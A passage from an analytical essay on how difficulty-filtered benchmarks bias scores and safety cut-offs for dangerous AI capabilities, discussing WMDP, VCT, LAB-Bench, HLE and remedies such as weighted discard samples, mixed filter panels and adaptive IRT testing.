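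| DNA synthesis screening | All 5 criteria met for all 10 pathogens, by one method (low concern) or by every method (high concern) | All 5 met for 1 of 10 |
| RNA prediction and design | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people; a higher mark is above the best person | Above the 75th percentile on both |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a simple use of ESM-2, a protein model | Better |

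Passing a mark does not settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed CB-1 and gave it the matching safeguards, as it had with earlier models. The model passed marks on both CB-2 tests, but Anthropic ruled that it had not crossed CB-2, because people who worked with it found its ideas unoriginal and its strategic judgment poor. In June, Anthropic had called the same ruling on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

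OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Critical level for cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, then unreleased, and cited test results and expert assessments. The next month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

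Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route if nobody took precautions. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the same basic structure and dates the latest version it covers to April 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

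Developers can require evidence that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or they can add safeguards unless they can rule the danger out. The second approach depends on trustworthy low scores, and difficulty filtering makes low scores less trustworthy than high ones. A model that does well on items an earlier model failed has probably shown real ability, but one that does badly on them may still be very capable.

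### One cut-off in two subjects

In the earlier worked example, a new model with an ability of 2 in both subdomains scored 66.5% on the retained items in B and 58.5% on those in A. If the threshold were 60%, the model would cross it in B but not in A. A developer who relied on these scores would add safeguards only for B, although the model is equally able in both.

According to the item response curve, a model needs an ability of about 2.07 to score 60% on the retained items in A, but only 1.65 in B. On the full candidate pools, those abilities would give scores of 79.6% and 74.2%. The cut-off is therefore stricter in A, the filter model's better subject. This is backwards for safety, because the warning comes later in the subject where existing models were already stronger.

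### What a low score leaves out

The delay can be much longer in subjects where the filter model was very good. The table shows the earlier formula's results for three subjects, assuming a 60% cut-off and a new model that solves everything the filter model solved.

| Share of the pool the filter model solves | Retained-item score of a new model that solves 85% of the pool | Share of the pool a new model must solve to reach the cut-off |
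|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 68% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 25% | 92% |

In the last row, a model that can answer 85% of the questions about a dangerous subject scores 25%, which badly understates its knowledge. Real models don't solve everything their predecessors solved, so the delay would usually be somewhat shorter.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that a model with a low score on their multiple-choice test probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A model with a high score may still be safe, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. This common way of interpreting low scores is reasonable for a test that includes both easy and hard questions, but it fails if the makers have removed every question whose answer an earlier model knew.

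In 2024, GPT-4 scored 81.6% on WMDP's biology questions, 59.7% on chemistry and 51.8% on cybersecurity. If Li and colleagues had removed every question GPT-4 answered correctly in one attempt, they would have kept about 280 of 1,520 biology questions, 166 of 412 chemistry questions and 1,072 of 2,225 cybersecurity questions. Biology's share of the test would have fallen from 37% to 18%. A later model with the same knowledge of biology as GPT-4 might have scored close to zero on the remaining biology questions.

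### Marks that no model can reach

Wrong answer keys can cause a different kind of false reassurance. In the earlier example with 34.5% wrong keys, even a perfectly accurate model could never reach a cut-off of 80%. One review of biology, chemistry and health questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) put the rate of disputed answers at 18%. If that share of keys were wrong, a model would have to solve about 98% of the sound items to reach the same cut-off.

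Comparisons with experts are less vulnerable to this problem, because experts also lose marks when the answer key is wrong. Wrong keys shrink a model's lead over experts or over another model, but they don't reverse it if both sides lose the same marks.

Automated grading can have the same effect as a wrong answer key. Anthropic warns that the grader for its DNA synthesis screening test may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that would not work. The low-concern mark requires a model to pass five criteria for each of ten pathogens, or 50 checks. Suppose, for illustration, that each check wrongly rejected a valid answer 1% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect set of answers would then pass all 50 only 61% of the time, or 8% of the time if the error rate were 5%. A mark that allows no mistakes therefore needs an extremely reliable grader. Anthropic plans to stop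 using this test, partly because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work in practice.

### Comparing models with experts

A model's score is more informative when people have taken the same test, and developers use such comparisons to justify safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justified strong protections partly on the grounds that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. But difficulty filtering can make a model look much worse than experts when the two are equally capable.

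Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 candidate items and a group of experts also solves 60. Suppose also that their successes are independent, so the experts do equally well on the items the model solves and those it fails. If the benchmark's makers use this model as the filter, they keep the 40 items it failed. The table also includes a newer model that solves the same 60 items and ten more.

| | All 100 items | The 60 discarded items | The 40 retained items |
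|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Filter model | 60% | 100% | Near 0% |
| Newer model | 70% | 100% | 25% |

The experts and the filter model tied on the original pool of 100 items, but the experts lead by almost 60 points on the 40 items retained for the published test. The newer model is ten points ahead of the experts on the pool but 35 points behind them on the published test. If the threshold were "as good as experts", the newer model would not cross it until it solved 24 of the 40 retained items, which means 84 of the original 100. By then it would be 24 points ahead of the experts on the pool.

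The error is smaller if people and models find the same items hard. If the experts had solved 48 of the discarded items and 12 of the retained ones, they would have tied with the filter model on the pool but scored 30% on the retained items. The newer model would match that score by solving 72 of the 100 items instead of 84. Chance failures also reduce the error, because the filter model would solve some of the retained items on a second attempt.

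Selecting items that people fail has the opposite effect. If the makers kept the 40 items the experts failed, the model would score 60% on them and the experts close to zero. Even when both sides answer the same questions, an expert baseline is therefore fair only if the items were not chosen based on either side's failures.

### How current tests chose their questions

#### The Virology Capabilities Test

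The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the VCT, a set of multiple-choice virology questions, some with images. Experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5.

Using a model to filter questions for difficulty would normally lower models' scores relative to experts' scores, so it is a poor explanation for the models' lead of more than 30 points. The result is good evidence that these models know more than the experts did about the test questions, however the makers chose them. But the experts' score no longer separates current models, since all three score more than twice as high.

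Small differences between models on the VCT mean little. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by three points before Anthropic recently updated its version of the test to support newer models' reasoning settings, and now trails by four. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. The seven-point shift is almost as large as the eight-point gap between subdomains in the worked example.

#### WMDP and its shortcut-filtered version

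Academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP's questions after working out how an attacker might use a language model. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues do not describe removing questions because models could answer them, so the bias described above does not apply to the original test.

They did remove questions that contained sensitive information, including 122 on biology. They kept these as a private set and tested two models on them, before and after a procedure designed to make the models forget hazardous knowledge. Each model scored about the same on the private set as on the public biology questions. Most difficulty-filtered benchmarks lack this kind of check, because their makers rarely report how later models do on the discarded items.

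A later version did use models to select questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied whether leaving texts on biological threats out of a model's training keeps it ignorant of the subject. The team found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so some models might do well without knowing much biology. To find questions with such shortcuts, the team showed Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B only the answer options. The models scored between 50% and 55%, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. The team dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly and kept the other 868.

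This filter targets shortcuts, but it also made the test harder. Six small open models scored between 61% and 72% on all the questions and between 52% and 65% on the retained ones, and their order did not change. With a cut-off of 60%, all six would pass on the full set but only two would pass on the retained questions. A filter can therefore change which models cross a threshold without changing their ranking.

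The format of the questions mattered even more. The team also tested the same six models on a selection of 1,076 questions without listing the answer options together. It calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer and counted the most likely answer as the model's choice. The models scored between 36% and 50%, so none would have passed.

Some of the 405 discarded questions probably tested real knowledge too. In one published example, only the correct option of the four is true, so a model that knows the biology can find it without seeing the question. The team's results support this explanation. On the discarded questions, a model trained on ordinary data scored 73.3%, while a model trained without most texts on biological threats scored 49.1%, half as far above random guessing. On the retained questions, they scored 43.2% and 34.7%, so the second model's lead over guessing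 was again about half the first's. If the discarded questions had tested only exam tricks, leaving out those texts should have made much less difference.

A model trained with a less strict exclusion of biology texts lost only a third of its lead on the discarded questions, so shortcuts probably played some part. Familiarity with biological terms may also help a model to exploit shortcuts. Even so, the shortcut filter seems to have acted partly as a difficulty filter, and scores on the 868 remaining questions may understate what models know. This matters less for comparing ways of removing knowledge, which is how *Deep Ignorance* used the questions, than it would for a safety cut-off.

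#### LAB-Bench and LABBench2

LAB-Bench tests practical skills in biology research, such as finding information in papers and correcting laboratory protocols. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included it among the tests for biological risk. Anthropic could not rule out that the model crossed the threshold for ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, and released it under those safeguards. The card for Mythos 5.1 no longer lists LAB-Bench among the tests for biological and chemical risk.

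*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to LAB-Bench with more than 1,900 tasks. Experts who had a PhD or were completing one wrote most of the questions on scientific literature, and a program used templates to generate the 400 questions on DNA and protein sequences. Reviewers checked whether the experts' questions were clear and their answers correct. The paper does not describe removing questions that models solved, so there is no reason to assume a difficulty-filtering bias.

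Laurent and colleagues made the tasks more realistic by asking for open answers instead of multiple choice and by requiring models to find the right paper or file themselves. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on these tasks than on LAB-Bench, so the changes restored room for improvement without using any model's failures to select the questions.

A developer who replaced LAB-Bench with LABBench2 would need a new cut-off score. They could not use human scores on LAB-Bench to set it, because the tasks have changed. Models had already surpassed human performance on some parts of LAB-Bench, but the main LABBench2 results compare models' scores only with one another and with results on the older test.

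Laurent and colleagues also warn that a model's average score on the sequence questions can hide weaknesses in particular skills. Models did well at judging the overall complexity of a sequence but badly at tasks that depend on locating an exact part of it. If a dangerous task depends on one of these weak skills, the average will exaggerate the danger, even when nobody has filtered the items.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

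HLE is the clearest case of difficulty filtering, but its organisers banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction. A high score shows expert-level ability on academic questions and is at most indirect evidence about weapons-related capabilities.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* nevertheless presents HLE as a common reference point for policymakers discussing risks and possible governance measures. It also acknowledges that the low scores at release were partly by design. A policymaker who took GPT-4o's 2.7% as evidence that the model knew almost no advanced chemistry would therefore have misunderstood the test.

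### Are hard items the ones that matter?

There is a good reason to test dangerous capabilities with hard items. The answers to easy biology questions are in textbooks, so a model that provides them gives an attacker little extra help. An attacker's main obstacle may be a few difficult steps that require rare expertise. If so, a test of mostly easy items would give high scores for harmless knowledge and hide differences in how well models handle those steps.

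This argument works best for thresholds such as CB-2, which concern whether a model could replace the world's leading specialists. If every route to a new weapon requires at least one step that current models can't help with, a low score on such steps is reassuring, even if the model does well on the rest.

Difficulty filtering works much less well for thresholds concerning help for non-experts. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among developers around this kind of threshold. A non-expert may need help with many things that existing models already do well, such as explaining specialised knowledge or finding out why a procedure failed. If a project has ten steps and an existing model can help with nine, a difficulty-filtered test would cover only the tenth. For someone who can get help with that step elsewhere, how dangerous the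 model is depends on the other nine, which the test doesn't measure.

The items a filter model fails may also not be the ones that stop people, because the model may have misread an image or the answer key may be wrong. A filter can't identify which steps matter. That requires a threat model, an account of how someone might cause harm and what stands in the way. Li and colleagues wrote theirs before collecting questions. Once a threat model exists, a filter can make the test harder.

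Harder tests are needed. Anthropic no longer gives much weight to its older automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models have surpassed the highest human scores on many of them. Once every model exceeds a test's threshold, the test can't show how far beyond it they are or whether they are approaching a more serious one. Filtering is an easy way to restore that information.

The cut-off has to change when the test is filtered. Suppose experts judge that danger begins when a model can solve 80% of a pool of items, and the filter removes the 70% that the filter model solves. If new models also solve everything the filter model solved, the equivalent cut-off on the remaining items is (80 - 70) / (100 - 70), or 33%. If the developer leaves the cut-off at 80%, a model won't reach it until it solves 94% of the full pool.

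Anthropic handled a similar problem sensibly in its RNA test. It found that two new measures separated recent models better than the original ones, and began to report both. It kept the thresholds for notable capability on the original measures, so they still matched how the 57 people had been scored. The company that runs the test has given it to people since 2018, so today's language models are unlikely to have influenced the choice of task.

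### Uplift trials and expert judgment

Developers don't rely on benchmark scores alone. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much a model's help improves people's work on a task. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful it was. Neither method is limited to questions that an earlier model failed, so both can reveal abilities that a filtered benchmark would miss.

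Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and none of the experts gave a 4. In a separate exercise, biologists worked with specialists in language models to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than teams of general microbiologists, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

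Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk from models of this class. In its independent review of the CB-2 ruling, MCNAIR also notes that the ruling depends on evaluations that require a lot of human work. A moderate bias in one automated score would probably not have changed the ruling.

Expert judgment has its own weaknesses. Two of the chemistry experts considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. One unusual rating can greatly affect the result of such a small panel, which could not detect a shift of eight percentage points in ability. Anthropic also says that even experienced researchers find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model, so experts may underestimate what it can do.

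Human evaluation also can't correct a low score if the low score is why the model was never sent for human evaluation. Li and colleagues suggest that a model above some cut-off on WMDP could go on to more thorough testing, such as red teaming by biosecurity experts. This is a sensible use of an inexpensive test if the test includes the full range of questions. With a difficulty-filtered test, the experts could clear harmless high-scoring models but would never see dangerous low-scoring ones. If the test missed three of every ten dangerous models, even a perfect human evaluation afterwards would catch only seven.

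Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials and other costly methods for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable if Anthropic has good evidence that the model is no more capable than earlier ones. If the evidence came mainly from filtered benchmarks, the model could have improved in a subject where the filter model was already strong but still have scored low there, which would make a trial seem unnecessary.

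## Building hard benchmarks with less bias

Benchmark makers can reduce these biases without giving up hard questions. Each method corrects some of the biases and has its own drawbacks, and makers can combine several methods.

### Keeping a sample of the discarded items

The cheapest repair is to keep a random sample of the discarded items and test later models on it as well as on the retained items. Each sampled item then counts several times, to stand for the discarded items that nobody kept. Survey statisticians use the same weighting when they interview a larger share of some groups than of others. The weight *w* is the number of items discarded divided by the number sampled:

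estimated pool score = (right answers on retained items + w × right answers on sampled discards) / (retained items + w × sampled discards)

In subdomain A of the worked example, the filter kept 212 of 1,000 candidates and discarded 788. Suppose the makers keep 79 of the discards, each with a weight of 10. The new model should solve about 124.2 of the retained items and 66.5 of the sampled discards. Its estimated score is therefore (124.2 + 665) / (212 + 790), or 78.8%. This matches its score on the full pool but uses 291 items instead of 1,000.

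The price is a random error, because another draw of 79 items would give a slightly different estimate. If the model solves a share *q* of all *D* discarded items and the makers sample *n* of them, the standard error is about:

share of the pool discarded × √(q × (1 - q) / n × (1 - n/D))

Here *q* is 84%. The table shows how the error falls as the makers keep more of the discards.

| Discards kept | Weight of each | Total items | Standard error |
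|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39.4 | 232 | 6.3 points |
| 79 | 10.0 | 291 | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 3.9 | 412 | 1.8 points |
| 400 | 2.0 | 612 | 1.0 point |

If the makers also keep a tenth of the discards in subdomain B, the standard error there is 1.9 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two subdomains is about 3.6 points. This smaller random error replaces a systematic error of eight points, and the makers can reduce it further by keeping more items.

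A plain random sample of 291 candidates would estimate the pool score more precisely, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The weighted design is less precise because it draws 212 of its 291 items from the hardest part of the pool, but it makes sense for benchmark makers who want a hard test and a fair subject profile from the same items.

Weighting restores the pool's mix of subjects and difficulty, and it removes the penalty on the filter model's family. It also reduces the share of items with wrong answer keys. In the earlier chemistry example, that share would fall from 34.5% of the retained items to 5% of the weighted test, as in the pool, so a perfectly accurate model could score 95% instead of 65.5%. Weighting can't correct imbalances already in the pool.

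Reviewing the sample adds some work, because the sampled discards need the same expert check as the retained items. If 60 of the 79 pass, each still has a weight of 10, and the formula adjusts the size of the pool. The method works poorly when writers revise a question until the model fails. Makers of such benchmarks could instead commission some questions from people who can't see the model's answers.

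The case for weighting rests more on this arithmetic than on experiments with filtered benchmarks. Related evidence comes from prompt tuning, where developers try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that such scores can be too high and change which system a developer would choose. The paper's protocol, which scores the chosen prompts on items not used to choose them, stayed close to the correct value. Sampling from the discarded items similarly adds items that the filter model's failures did not select.

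### Mixing the filter panel

Filtering with a panel of models from several families spreads out the penalty that a single filter model would impose on its own family. Suppose a pool of 1,000 items contains 100 that every model fails and 500 that every model solves. Each of four families, W, X, Y and Z, also has 100 items that only its own models fail, so every family scores 80% on the pool. The table shows the results of filtering with models from X alone and with models from X, Y and Z.

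| The item stays if | Items retained | Score of X | Score of Y and Z | Score of W | Items that every model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is no filter | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| X fails | 200 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| at least one of X, Y and Z fails | 400 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| X, Y and Z all fail | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the lenient panel rule, X, Y and Z tie again, but W leads them by 25 points because no model from W helped to choose the items. A panel is therefore fair only between the families on it. Benchmark makers should also use the same number of models from each family. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) didn't do this, since four of the six models on its panel for text questions came from OpenAI.

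No panel can correct for weaknesses that all models share. If every family misreads the same kind of diagram, items with those diagrams become more common under every rule in the table. So do items with wrong answer keys, because an accurate model from any family fails them. If 30 of the 100 items that every model fails have wrong keys, the share of wrong keys rises from 3% of the pool to 7.5% of the items kept under the lenient panel rule and 30% under the strict one.

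### ArenaBencher

Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ARENABENCHER*, built a changing panel into a system that rewrites existing benchmarks to make them harder. For each original question, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o describes the skill that the question tests and writes five new versions with answers.
2. GPT-4o then checks each version and rejects those with a wrong answer or a different purpose.
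3. Three models from a pool of six attempt the remaining versions. The program favours models that it has used less often, so that all six get about the same number of turns.
4. The three versions on which these models do worst become examples for the next round of writing. After three rounds, the hardest version replaces the original question.

The team compared this with a version that consults one model per question, using GSM8K's school maths problems, CommonsenseQA and a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. Consulting three models made all three tests harder for all six models. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 12.8 to 47.7 points with three models and by 6.0 to 34.6 points with one. This is good evidence that a panel is better at finding weaknesses that many models share.

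The evidence on fairness is much weaker. ArenaBencher's fairness score is 100% minus the average distance of the models' failure rates from their mean. Its separability score, meant to measure how well a test distinguishes models, is the average distance of their accuracies from the mean. A failure rate is 100% minus accuracy, so the two scores always add up to 100%, apart from rounding. A test that every model failed completely would score 100% on fairness. A panel of three models produced a higher fairness score than a single model on CommonsenseQA (92.8% versus 90.6%) and on harmful requests (85.5% versus 81.8%), but a slightly lower one on GSM8K (87.8% versus 88.7%). None of these figures shows whether the panel reduced bias against a model family.

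The changes in accuracy by family are more informative. The pool contained three Llama models, two Qwen models and one Mistral model, so giving each model equal turns gave Llama half of them. On GSM8K, the three-model version lowered accuracy by an average of 40 points for Llama, 34 for Qwen and 13 for Mistral, and the Mistral model overtook two Llama models that had led it by more than 20 points. These drops are consistent with a penalty proportional to a family's share of the panel, although Mistral might also have memorised less of the original test. The pattern did not recur on CommonsenseQA, where Qwen's accuracy fell the most. The one-model version also seems to have switched models between questions, so the experiment did not compare a panel with a single fixed filter.

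Three experts checked 100 of the rewritten GSM8K questions and judged 96 to be correct and 95 to test the original skill. In one published failure, the new question left out a time needed to solve it. Every model on the panel fails an unsolvable question like this, so it looks like an excellent hard question.

### Judging difficulty by people

Benchmark makers can avoid the filter model's profile by using human evidence to choose items. GPQA Diamond requires two independent experts to answer each question correctly, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged few of its labels. This rule controls quality better than difficulty, because it favours items that experts find easy. Suppose experts solve half of the candidate items 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Two experts will both solve an easier item 81% of the time and a harder one 25% of the time. Experts'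 average success rate rises from 70% on the pool to 81% on the selected items. The two validators score 100% on those items because of the selection rule, so a fair human baseline needs new experts.

Benchmark makers could also make the test hard by keeping only questions that people from other fields fail, or by selecting tasks by how long an expert needs to do them. Unlike a subject quota alone, including equal numbers of ten-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks in each subject balances difficulty as well as each subject's weight, provided that an hour of work is equally demanding in each field.

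Human selection also affects subjects differently. If the chemists are more experienced than the lawyers, the chemistry questions that pass the two-expert rule will be harder than the law questions that do. Having two experts spend half an hour each on 1,000 items takes 1,000 hours, and two answers give only a rough idea of an item's difficulty. The resulting test may also be too easy for models, which can finish in seconds some calculations that would take a person all afternoon.

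Benchmark designers could have people set the mix of difficulty in each subject and use a model only to check that scores have room to rise. If models already solve almost everything, it is better to write longer or harder tasks for every subject than to delete the solved ones, because deleting them would bring back the filter's bias.

### HLE-Diamond

Equal quotas fix how much each subject counts. For example, HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in October. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the company's Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests.

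The equal split between reasoning and knowledge questions affects the gap between leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but Opus scored 58% on knowledge and Astra scored 50%, so Opus led by four points overall, 68% to 64%. Its lead would have been 5.6 points if knowledge questions had made up 70% of the test, and 2.4 points if they had made up 30%.

The quota doesn't show that these models are better at reasoning than at knowledge. HLE-Diamond is a version of HLE, so most of its questions presumably passed HLE's filter in 2024. If the filter models at the time were better at recalling facts than at long reasoning, the surviving knowledge questions would be harder, which could explain the gap. More of the knowledge questions might also have wrong answer keys.

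The announcement does not explain how the two organisations chose the 1,000 questions or whether models took part in the refinement. The categories are also very broad. A test with 500 knowledge questions can still have too few on law, so subject scores need a quota for each subject. Smaller quotas make those scores noisier. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 500 questions and 7.1 with 50.

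### The CritPt v2 hard subset

The same index includes a much smaller filtered test with a public selection rule. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. Seven frontier models attempted each question five times, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that they solved in every attempt, leaving 40.

This rule is lenient, since one error in 35 attempts keeps a question. If every model solves a question 98% of the time and the attempts are independent, the question still has a 51% chance of staying. The filter removes only questions that all seven models answered correctly on every attempt, so it does not penalize any of the seven relative to another. The unanimous rule in SMART filtering has the same property.

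Filtering enlarges the gaps between models' scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both also solve all 30 discarded questions, they score 84% and 78% on the full 70, and Astra's lead shrinks from 11 points to six. Readers who know the filtering rule can make this correction. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* also lists the full CritPt v2 among the tests that the company reports separately.

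The original CritPt covered about a dozen subfields of physics, according to Epoch AI. If the revised version has the same range, its 40 questions leave only three or four per subfield, too few for a useful quota or score for each one. The announcement doesn't list the seven models or the number of questions removed from each subfield, and outsiders can't work these out because the questions are private.

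### Choosing items for each model

A benchmark maker can also keep the whole pool and give each model only the items that suit its level. Educational tests have long done this by giving a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*.

They first calibrated the difficulty and discrimination of every item with the answers of 102 models from a public leaderboard, leaving out the six models they planned to test and their relatives. The test itself relies on *Fisher information*, a measure of how much an answer to an item narrows down a model's ability:

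information = a² × P(right) × (1 - P(right))

The program gives the model the item with the most information at its current ability estimate, then re-estimates its ability from all its answers so far. It repeats these steps until it reaches a set number of items or a chosen standard error.

For a model of ability 2 and items with a discrimination of 1, an item of difficulty 2 has an information value of 0.25 and an item of difficulty -2 has 0.018. One item matched to the model's ability gives about as much information as 14 of the very easy ones. In the pool for subdomain A, a test made only of items of difficulty 2 would need half as many questions as a random selection to reach the same precision.

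Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on 2,802 combinations of benchmarks and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. In the table, rank error is how far a score on one benchmark misses the model's rank on another test of the same skill. Variation is how much scores change between neighbouring checkpoints. Lower is better for both.

| Measure | Items | Random items, percentage score | Random items, IRT score | Adaptive items, IRT score |
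|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Variation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Variation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

IRT scoring accounts for most of the improvement in rank error, and adaptive item selection for most of the reduction in variation. The method also beat two fixed hard subsets with the same number of items. On ARC, its rank error was 14.0, compared with 15.9 for SMART's subset. On MMLU, it was 8.3, compared with 14.5 for the hard subset MAGI. Adaptive tests of 100 MMLU items contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled items, compared with 0.75 in random tests. Mislabelled items usually have low discrimination, so adaptive selection avoids them, while a difficulty filter keeps them.

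Adaptive choice does not bias the ability estimate if the IRT model holds. The probability of everything that happened in a test has two parts:

P(answers and choices given ability) = ∏ P(answer given ability and item) × ∏ P(choice of item given earlier answers)

The program chooses each item based only on earlier answers, so the second product is the same for every possible ability and doesn't affect which one fits best. Estimates from a short test are still noisy, and the method pulls them towards the average because it starts from an assumed spread of abilities.

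If the IRT model does not hold, adaptive testing may give different items to models from different families, and any bias in those items then affects the comparison. It may also select mostly maths items because they discriminate best, so that a score reported as general ability mostly reflects maths. Benchmark makers can prevent this with a quota for each subject or a separate adaptive test in each, which requires more items.

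Poor calibration is another risk, because the program selects items with high discrimination, and some only appear to have it by chance. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) calibrated the same items on two halves of a group of models. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Assuming in advance that extreme values are rare raised the figure to 68%. With this correction, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate the full score on several safety benchmarks, which reduced the amount of testing by 97% to 99%.

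*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) calibrated items on 12 models, then left out each model in turn, and the difficulties remained stable. This offers some reassurance about small panels. But dropping one model leaves other models from the same family in the data, so dropping a whole family would be a stronger check.

A fixed set of informative items cannot replace a test that adapts to each model. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) found that selecting such a set consistently increased the error in predicting models' full scores, often while cutting the test to fewer than 200 items. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared 15 ways of filtering items and warns that keeping only a narrow band, such as items that models solve 30% to 70% of the time, reduces total information. An item outside the band for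 an average model may be the right difficulty for a much stronger or weaker one.

Adaptive testing doesn't create hard items. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items all their calibration models failed receive the same maximum difficulty, which leaves no basis for choosing among them when testing a stronger model. Benchmark makers must therefore recalibrate as models improve and keep adding harder items. The experiments tested models during training, most with about seven billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size for frontier models.

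### What to publish

Most of these corrections are possible only if the makers keep records while they build the test. A benchmark paper should publish:

- The exact version of every filter model, its settings, the number of attempts per item and the full rule for keeping an item. The published rule for KMMLU-Hard did not fit its scores, and nobody outside the team could find out why.
- The number of candidates in each subject and the number that the filter removed. Removals for poor quality or duplication need a separate count, which SuperGPQA did not give.
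- The discarded items, or a random sample from each subject, with the filter models' answers. If the items are hazardous, the makers can keep them private and publish later models' scores on them.
- Every model's answer to every item, with missing answers marked separately from wrong ones. Stanford's public table for HLE, the test by Phan and colleagues, uses this format.
- The filter models' scores from a fresh run, in a separate group from other models. Models that share a developer or a pretrained base with a filter model need their own group too.

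If benchmark makers publish all their items, future models may train on them. Kelly and colleagues released about 20% of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam, in a sample that preserves the mix of categories. Makers could divide their discarded items in the same way, publishing some for inspection and keeping the rest to test new models.
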